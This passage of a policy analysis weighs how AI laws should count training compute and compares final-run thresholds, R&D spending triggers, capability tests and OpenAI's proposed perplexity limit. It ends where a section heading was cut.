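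A better defence of counting only the final run is that the count can still work as a filter when it omits most compute, provided the omitted compute is proportional to the compute in final runs. If every developer used nine FLOP on research for each FLOP in its final runs, a threshold of 10²⁵ on final runs would catch the same models as a threshold of 10²⁶ on everything. The more this ratio varies between developers, the less reliable the narrow count becomes. In Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at all three, but the share differed between them.

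### Models that slip under the threshold

Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error for a filter than flagging a harmless one. A closer look can clear a harmless model with modest effort, but a dangerous model below the threshold never gets that closer look. Defenders of the filter rely on regular revision and the power to designate individual models to deal with such cases.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to re-examine the threshold at least every couple of months. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, with a standing expert body that can call one sooner. They aim to keep the 10 to 20 most advanced models in scope, which they thought already required a higher EU threshold. They also considered a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. But developers would find it hard to plan around, and leading companies could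 influence it by choosing what to disclose.

Revision has not worked well so far, since the EU threshold is still at its original level. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" but sets no timetable. The lack of a timetable may be part of the problem. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

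Moving the threshold also cannot correct for differences between developers or for a change in what makes models capable. In their joint article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers say periodic updates to the threshold would be enough if the only change were more efficient pre-training. They think updates alone are likely not enough now, because developers increasingly rely on other methods whose effect per FLOP is poorly understood. They still think compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny.

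The researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues replied that the Commission can designate such models individually, so it need not lower the threshold and cover many harmless ones. This is a good answer when the regulator knows what a model can do. But that evidence usually comes from tests on a finished model, so designation gives up the early warning that made compute an attractive measure. Designation is also unavailable under the three US state laws, whose definition of a frontier model includes a compute threshold and no way to designate a model below it.

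## The case for counting more of the compute behind a model

Other researchers accept compute thresholds but think the laws count too little of the compute behind a model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that unclear rules leave loopholes, and they propose seven principles for a counting standard. The principles are meant to make the count harder to game, avoid penalising responsible safety work, and let companies and countries apply the standard consistently.

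### Everything upstream of the finished system

The first principle covers compute "upstream of the final system". That would include a developer's own experiments and failed runs, which the EU and the three US states leave out. For the invented model described earlier, the total would be nearly eight times the EU count and nearly ten times the states' count.

If lawmakers counted more of the compute behind a model, they would have to raise the thresholds or cover many more models. A wider count with a higher threshold would also cover different developers. Suppose one company uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its final run and 3 × 10²⁵ on everything else, while a second uses 8 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ on final runs covers only the first company, while a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ on the total covers only the second. The second company's model may well be the stronger one if its private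 research led to more efficient training. The wider count is the better filter in this case only if research compute makes models more capable.

A wide count also leaves fewer boundaries for a developer to exploit. Erben and colleagues prefer a narrow count, but they recognise that any definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply on paper and defeat its purpose. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the total under the Commission's guidelines is 10²⁶ FLOP, the sum of all the parts. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, because they argue that the combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have. They concede that a developer could hide compute under their rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

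Even a broad count has to exclude some compute. But if Casper and his co-authors' exemption for openly available resources covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the total no longer indicates how capable a model is. A university that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B with 10²² FLOP has a model about as capable as the original, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but its total would include only the 10²². The exemption is reasonable for finding the organisations pushing the frontier forward, but misleading for finding every capable model.

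CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sees the lack of a common standard for recording compute use as a problem in itself. Shared accounting principles let an investor compare two firms' finances and let one firm combine its records from several banks, but compute has no generally accepted equivalent. Many large companies have built their own systems for logging which project used which chips, but sometimes even two divisions of one company keep records that can't be compared. CSET wants the standards bodies NIST, ISO and IEEE to develop a standard with the companies that already track their use. Usage logs would supply much of the data for a count that goes beyond the final training run, because they also cover experiments.

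### Whether safety work should count

The third principle exempts compute used only to reduce risk. Without an exemption, a developer close to a threshold would have a reason to do less safety work. Suppose a developer has used 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and plans to use another 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model to refuse dangerous requests. This training would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. The developer would avoid the presumption of systemic risk, and the duties that follow, by skipping it.

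This incentive affects few developers as long as safety training takes only a few percent of the total compute. Only a project within a few percent above the threshold could fall below it by cutting safety training, and the EU's 30% margin of error is much larger than that difference.

The European Commission (2025) counts the compute used for safety fine-tuning, because fine-tuning updates the model's parameters. Its exemption for red-teaming probably ends if the developer trains on the results. The successful attacks are then private training data, and the compute used to generate them has improved the model.

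Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to distinguish from capability training and can itself make a model more capable. Developers use preference tuning, for example, to make answers both safer and more helpful. In the case that Erben and colleagues examine, it raised a model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. A regulator enforcing an exemption would have to judge what each training run was for, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe their runs as safety work.

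The word "only" in the third principle resolves part of this objection, since training with a mixed purpose would still count. But most safety training has a mixed purpose, so in practice the exemption would shrink to roughly the EU's list of evaluations and red-teaming, plus safety research that doesn't alter the released model.

The more compute a rule counts, the more it needs an exemption for safety research. A company might use a lot of compute to study how its older models work inside, in order to detect deception. The EU's present rules leave out this compute if it improves the new model only through what people learn from it. A count of everything upstream would include it unless the law made an exception.

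| Compute used for | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Count | Leave out if only people learn from them | Leave out |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | Count | Count | Leave out |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Leave out if they only reduce risk | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Leave out |
| Safety fine-tuning | Leave out if it only reduces risk | Count | Count |

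### Chip records and formulas

The main objection to a wider count, that nobody could check it, is partly true. But a narrow count also has difficulties, which depend on how the developer measures compute.

A hardware-based estimate, calculated from chip time, includes all the work the chips did but can't show what it was for. When several processes share a chip, current tools can't measure how much each one uses it. A developer might therefore have to run counted and uncounted work on different chips, which can slow communication between the two. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise lawmakers not to exclude specific techniques from the definition. This advice is in tension with their own definition, which leaves out reusable synthetic data and experiments. The advice fits a wide count better, because a regulator who wants the total doesn't need to sort the work by technique.

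Hardware estimates still depend on assumptions. In one worked example, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a model that trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Across the usual utilisation range of 20% to 60%, the total would be between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³. Numerical precision adds more uncertainty, because a chip typically works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and its usage log doesn't record the two separately when they run side by side. Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the faster speed, which may overstate the total. They would also accept averages in place of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

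An architecture-based estimate, which uses the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, can give a separate figure for each stage. But the formula has to fit the method. Three cases show how it can go wrong:

- **Repeated data.** Another of the Commission's example models trained on 61 billion tokens, 164 times over. Using the size of the data set instead of the 10 trillion tokens processed would make the estimate 164 times too low.
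- **Frozen parameters.** When a developer adds image recognition to a language model, it may keep some of the old parameters fixed. These take about 4 FLOP per token instead of 6.
- **Very simple arithmetic.** BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with cheap operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 could fall as low as 0.16. They got this figure by dividing 6 by the energy saving, though, and energy is a poor guide to the number of operations.

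Counting more of the compute behind a model would make formulas take more work to use. Applying a formula to DeepMind's scaling study, for example, would require the number of parameters and training tokens for each of more than 400 models. Chip records would give the total without those details.

Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, as the official figure. They base this on the 23 models mentioned earlier, for which the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If one method gives 10²⁵ FLOP and the other 1.4 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.18 × 10²⁵. The draft guidance at the end of their study specifies the harmonic mean instead. For estimates this close the two means are almost the same, but if the estimates were 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the geometric mean would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean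 1.8 × 10²⁵, so a law would have to choose one. The Commission requires neither mean and lets developers use whichever estimation method they like.

Checking two estimates against each other is more useful than averaging them. Suppose chip records give 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the formula gives 7 × 10²⁴ because it leaves out the rollouts. The geometric mean is 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold, even though the chip records were right. It would be better to require the developer to explain the gap, then use whichever figure covers all the work that counts.

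The comparison also can't show how well the method would catch cheating, because the developers of all 23 models published enough detail for both calculations and so had little to hide. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and a gap between two and ten proves little. A dishonest developer could also invent two figures that agree.

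### What an outsider could verify

A regulator has two separate problems. A developer may understate a run that it has declared, or it may never declare the run.

For declared runs, the AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document its training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can demand these records. Energy use allows a third estimate of compute, because chip-hours can be inferred from it, but the developer supplies all of this information.

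Cloud companies could supply independent figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a cloud provider estimates how much compute a customer used over a period. No single job can exceed that total. If a company rented 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and owns no chips, the regulator can rule out a 10²⁵ FLOP run without knowing what the company used the compute for. The total is also closer to the figure a regulator needs for a wide count, although compute used to serve users must still be subtracted.

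Identifying which jobs are AI training is harder. Automatic classifiers have reached 95% accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But they do worse when a customer spreads training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against a customer who disguises the work.

Cloud records are also no more independent than a developer's own when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same company as its cloud provider, as some do. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets the EU obtain cloud records at all. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers to confirm the figures as proof of compliance.

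To find undeclared runs, regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. That threshold was too high to catch every relevant run, because a cluster one-tenth that size could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Erben and colleagues suggest rebuilding such a register from company announcements, chip makers' sales reports and, as a last resort, satellite images.

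The law could also require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The revoked order contained a version of this requirement for foreign customers. In 2026, US law imposes narrower duties as part of export control. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires certain buyers of advanced chips in China to screen their remote users. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, license applicants must also give the government a list of intended remote users in China and some other countries.

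Since 19 November 2026, a further rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These rules make some data centres find out who their customers are, but they don't require anyone to add up the compute behind a model or compare it with what the developer declared.

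A model's test results are another clue to how much compute went into it. Since performance tends to rise with training compute, a regulator could estimate compute from the results and investigate a model that does far better than its declared figure suggests. This could work for both declared and undeclared runs without access to the developer's chips. But a developer with unusually good methods would look the same as one that lied about its compute. The check is weakest for research compute, because a test score can't show whether a good method came from a guess that took little compute or from thousands of experiments. At most, an unexpectedly strong model is a reason to ask for the research records.

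Employees know things that neither tests nor chip records reveal, such as whether a run was really abandoned or became the basis of the released model. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, because the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to them. Erben and colleagues also want secure, anonymous channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies. Whistleblowing would be especially useful for a wide count, which depends heavily on how a company classifies its own projects. It can't replace regular checks, because it depends on somebody noticing a breach and taking the risk of reporting it.

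In the long run, chips could count their own operations. Nvidia's H100s already contain counters that do this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and a determined user could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to rely on.

### Compute bought through another company's API

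The fourth and sixth of the seven principles deal with queries that a developer buys from outside providers. A developer usually sends these queries through an API, an interface that lets its programs use a model running on the provider's chips. The developer might buy training examples this way, or have the provider's model grade answers from its own model.

The developer's chip records don't cover this work, because it ran on somebody else's hardware. The formula doesn't help much either, because it requires the number of active parameters, which providers of closed models seldom publish. If a developer buys a trillion tokens of training text, generating them took 10²³ FLOP if the provider's model has 50 billion active parameters, or 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, if it has 500 billion. The provider may also have generated several answers and returned only the best, in which case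 both figures are too low.

The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data and make no exception for data bought from others, so a developer that buys such data seems to have a duty to include a number it can't measure. But if bought data were left out, two companies could train on identical text and only the one that generated it would have to count the compute. Erben and colleagues warn against such artificial distinctions, and this is one of their reasons for leaving out reusable synthetic data altogether.

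The invoice could give a rough upper limit on the compute used. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $1 million of queries would correspond to at most 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The real amount would usually be lower, since the price includes the provider's profit and chips generating text run well below their peak speed. The limit would not hold if the provider sold at a loss, and a regulator would have to update the price every year as chips improve.

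The provider could settle the matter by stating how much compute each query used. But generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so anyone who knew the compute per token could halve it to estimate the number of active parameters, which developers often treat as a trade secret. A provider might agree to tell a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could then calculate the buyer's total without revealing the model's size to the buyer.

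## The case for regulating developers or testing capabilities instead

All the counting rules described so far assign compute to a particular model. Some policy researchers would drop that step. One proposal would regulate every company that spends enough on AI research, regardless of how much compute each of its models took to train. Another would base a developer's duties on what a model can do, or on how much AI speeds up the developer's own research.

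### The developer as the unit

The fullest argument for regulating companies is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment. Dean Ball has since joined OpenAI, a company the proposal would cover, and was its Head of Strategic Futures when he published *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law needs some rough proxy for risk, but they argue that training compute is becoming harder to define and a worse guide to what a system can do. If a model keeps learning after its release, "training" might include every operation used to serve customers, and a high total could simply mean that the model was popular. Or a developer might use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then train a strong successor with compute below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether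 the successor is covered because its predecessor was, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. They could settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently.

The alternative is a spending test. In the paper's sample wording, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing broadly capable AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because plans count, a company could come under the law before it had trained anything. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could also count compute spending alone or combine the two tests.

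A trigger based on a developer's total spending covers the experiments, failed runs and teacher models that current laws leave out, without anyone having to divide them among models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need fewer updates, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models.

A spending trigger would still need updating, because compute keeps getting cheaper. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, in two years a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will cover runs that cost half as much as today, while a fixed $1 billion trigger will leave out projects with twice as many operations. A fixed spending trigger therefore doesn't come to cover small firms, as a fixed compute threshold does, but it lets larger and larger projects go unregulated.

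All the compute behind the invented model from earlier cost about $57 million at 2024 prices, so its developer would fall far below the $1 billion trigger, even though EU law covers the model. The project twelve times as large, whose counted compute roughly reaches the US states' threshold, would use about $680 million of compute, and salaries could bring the total past $1 billion. The suggested trigger is therefore much closer to the American thresholds than to the European one.

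### Risks that belong to no single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. US regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, they mostly assess drugs one by one, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

Several risks in the paper arise from how a company operates. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the defenses against such theft. A company might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to meet a regulatory threshold. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be riskier than either alone.

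Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. If developers must report at each release, someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned version of an old model needs a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between. This duty would automatically cover unreleased models, so a regulator could learn of a promising experiment months before it led to a product.

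The trigger does not determine how strict the duties should be. The paper's examples range from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, US officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would directly bind all frontier AI developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Such a body would still need a test for who counts as a frontier developer.

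### Objections to a spending trigger

One objection to regulating developers is that a small company could build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers will always pose some risks that nobody else does, so regulating them is useful even if it isn't enough. For everyone behind the frontier, they concede that "we do not have any very good answer". Restricting who may possess strong models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse. How much the objection matters depends on how quickly developers that spend less catch up with the biggest spenders. If dangerous abilities stay with the leaders for years, a regulator has time to learn from them, but a lag of a few months leaves very little time.

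The opposite problem is a large company whose models are harmless. The sample definition excludes work on narrow systems, so it wouldn't cover a bank that spent $1 billion on fraud detection, but it would cover a company that spent as much on mediocre chatbots. Including the chatbot company hardly matters if its duty is to publish a report, but nuclear-style inspections would be hard to justify. The definition also depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the research, which gives a carmaker developing a talking driving system a reason to describe its aims narrowly.

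Companies might also split their spending among affiliates to keep each one below $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Banking regulators use common-control tests, for example, and labour law can treat several firms as one integrated enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion would be conspicuous because so few companies are near the frontier.

A less obvious difficulty is that the accounting method can determine whether a company reaches the $1 billion trigger. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for research over five years. If the law counts cash paid, the company is far above the trigger in the first year and may be below it in the next four. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, the figure is $600 million a year, and the chips alone never reach the trigger. Legislators would have to choose a method and also decide how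 to divide the cost of chips used for both serving customers and running experiments. Auditors are used to such problems, which is an advantage over counting FLOP.

### What a capability test has to show

A rule triggered by capabilities would cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, whether it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train. EU law already defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and uses compute only as a basis for presuming it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI standards body write a definition based on relevant capabilities that changes as models improve.

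A regulatory trigger set at a fixed test score would soon go out of date. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. A trigger of 85% would have picked out an exceptional model in 2023 but been of little use to a regulator two years later.

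The test also has to resemble the activity that could cause harm. A model's high score on a virology exam is weaker evidence of danger than a trial in which novices do noticeably better at laboratory work with the model's help. And the law has to set a threshold, even though experts disagree about which results should cause alarm.

If a model completes a dangerous task, the evaluator knows that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, may have fallen short. The model may have refused a request that it would have carried out if prompted more cleverly, or lacked a tool that a real attacker would supply. The failure may also be due to chance. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, someone who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance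 of succeeding at least once.

Tests also come later than a compute estimate because they need a model. A developer can test partly trained versions, but later reinforcement learning may change the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, which is when they are hardest to measure. A thief may already have copied a model's weights by the time the finished model triggers a duty to protect them.

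A strong objection to regulating models by their capabilities is that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them brought new duties. The law would then have to make testing compulsory and specify who must test. Requiring it of everybody would burden thousands of harmless projects, so in practice lawmakers would probably still need a compute or spending threshold to decide which developers must test.

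### How much AI speeds up research

Duties could instead depend on how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. The data scientist Ben Lorica argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that the share of model development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

That share differs from the speed-up. If AI did half of a project's work instantly, the project would finish at most twice as fast, because the other half would still take people as long as before. Measuring the speed-up requires knowing how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. A developer could have some teams work without AI for comparison, though this would slow them down. An evaluator could also give agents and human researchers the same problem and the same budget. Either way, the result depends on the company's staff, tools and chips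 as well as on the model, so this trigger is better applied to a developer than to a single model.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a yardstick that lies somewhere between compute and capability tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, an evaluator records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then calculates:

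**log-perplexity = average of −log(probability of the correct token)**

This is the loss that scaling laws describe. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for perplexity as a measure of AI capability and published the company's scores. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Perplexity would be the common measure, and a developer could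 pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

A perplexity limit can account for research that improves pre-training, which a FLOP count misses. In the earlier example, a private finding kept one developer's model below the EU threshold while a rival's equally capable model crossed it. If the finding improved pre-training, both models would predict text about equally well, and a perplexity limit would treat them alike. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), preferred perplexity to compute for a similar reason. Developers can also forecast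 loss from smaller runs, so a perplexity limit preserves some of the early warning that is lost with capability tests.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

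Loss measures only pre-training, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own curve supports Kaplan's point. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

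Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a developer can worsen the score without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z.

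Subtler tricks could work because even a large change in compute changes loss only slightly. In the 2020 scaling-law results, doubling the compute lowered loss by only about 3.4%. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.9, using natural logarithms. Its developer could train it to assign a 3% probability to a meaningless symbol in every prediction, then block that symbol whenever anyone uses the model. This would raise the loss by about 0.03, enough to hide a doubling of compute. An auditor who inspected the training code could catch this, and Larsen and his co-authors think a perplexity limit needs such auditors unless everyone trusts the companies.

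Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring programs a model trains on), and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's prediction about how companies would respond is less certain than his point about missing capabilities. Companies already have strong reasons to invest in reinforcement learning, though the limit would free up chips that they could otherwise have used for a larger pre-training run.

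Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support a perplexity limit despite all this, because an imperfect standard could be improved later. But they think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They also warn that companies would keep discovering more efficient methods under the limit, and that these unused discoveries could bring a sudden jump in capability if a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it. A perplexity limit doesn't restrict the research compute that produces those discoveries, so they would also restrict research on better pre-training methods.

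Kaplan suggests tracking loss alongside a model's capability once all its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research.

### Combining the triggers

California's SB 53 already combines a model test with a company test, because most of its duties apply only to developers with both a model above the compute threshold and large revenues. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought designs like this, in which a model brings its developer under company-wide rules, could be a sensible step towards a full spending trigger.

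Requiring a developer to meet both a compute test and a revenue test leaves two gaps. A company could train 50 models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which is more than $3 billion of compute at 2024 prices. None of the models would reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so SB 53 would impose no duties on the company, however large its revenue. Those models could still be strong, since 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. A start-up that has raised $5 billion, sells nothing and trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP would have to report safety incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework, because it has no revenue. A $1 billion research-spending trigger would cover both companies. So would a law that applied to any developer meeting either a compute test or a spending test, though it would regulate more firms.

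Regulators could also monitor other inputs, such as data, inference and algorithms, but each is harder to track than pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track pre-training through the scarce chips and energy it needed.

A developer could report how much private synthetic data it generates and how many reinforcement learning environments it uses, though neither number measures the quality of the data or environments. It could also report how much compute it uses to run models for its own staff. A sharp rise in that compute might mean that agents had taken over much of the research, or only that more employees had started using a chatbot.

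Algorithms are the most difficult, because a regulator can't easily describe in advance which discoveries should trigger a duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a precise description might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. Epoch AI estimates indirectly how much of models' improvement came from better software, by comparing their scores on its capabilities index with their training compute. This method could show a regulator that algorithms were advancing quickly across the industry, but it works only for models that already exist and whose training compute is known.

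### What each trigger would catch

The table compares a count of final-run compute with three of the alternatives, each used alone.

| Case | Final-run compute | Developer's R&D spending | Capability tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer runs experiments before its next big model | No | Yes | Only once there is a model to test | Only through a later model's score |
| Reinforcement learning makes a model much more capable | Only the compute it used | Yes, but not how capable the model is | Yes | No |
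| Large developer uses an unreleased model for its own research | If the run exceeds the threshold | Yes | If the law requires tests before internal use | If the score passes the limit |
| Spy steals a training method from a large developer | No | Yes, if duties include security | No | No |
| Small firm fine-tunes an open model on dangerous data | No | No | If somebody tests it | Probably not |

R&D spending is the only one of these triggers that covers experiments directly. But a budget doesn't show which experiments matter, so a regulator would need the developer's reports or its own inspections to find out. The small firm escapes every trigger except a capability test, and it would escape that too if the law required tests only from large developers.

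## How much compute goes to experiments and failed runs, and what it buys

Leaving research compute out of a count matters only if there is a lot of it and it makes models more capable. There is certainly a lot. At the three companies Epoch AI has estimates for, final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of spending on R&D compute. The rest paid for experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models the companies never released, and outsiders can't tell how much went to each.

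### Three companies

The figures for OpenAI come from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They put its 2024 spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was amortised, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years and recorded only one year's part. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion. The total would be $4 billion with no spread and $6 billion with a three-year spread, so the final runs' share would be about 12% or 8% respectively.

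Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final run of each model that OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The window starts a quarter later than the spending because a company pays for a model months before it comes out. These runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI estimated that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) gives a cost of about $390 million. The top of each range gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the R&D compute spending.

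The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so Denain and Wu had to estimate only the final runs. They converted each model's training compute into money:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × price of chip time**

On an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation takes 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Across the ranges that Denain and Wu allow for pre-training (15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3 an hour), the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew values from these ranges 50,000 times to get their error bars. In each draw they used one price and one utilisation for all the models, because they think both mostly reflect market conditions at the time. Errors in these values therefore don't average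 out between models.

| Company | Period of spending | Releases matched to it | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its disclosed spending covers only the compute it bought from others, not its own servers. The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Denain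 and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for it in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make the same FLOP cost roughly two to five times as much.

The one-quarter lag matters because spending grows so fast. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year. At that rate, spending in a window one quarter earlier is about 30% lower. If models come out two quarters after the spending, a share calculated as 10% with a one-quarter lag should be 14%.

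None of these corrections makes final runs the larger part of the compute, but they make the companies hard to compare. Final-run compute works as a filter if research compute is roughly proportional to it, and shares of 9.6% and 22.6% suggest that it isn't. But the interval for MiniMax's share without Hailuo contains all three companies' shares, so the real ratios could be nearly equal.

### What the 2026 filings add

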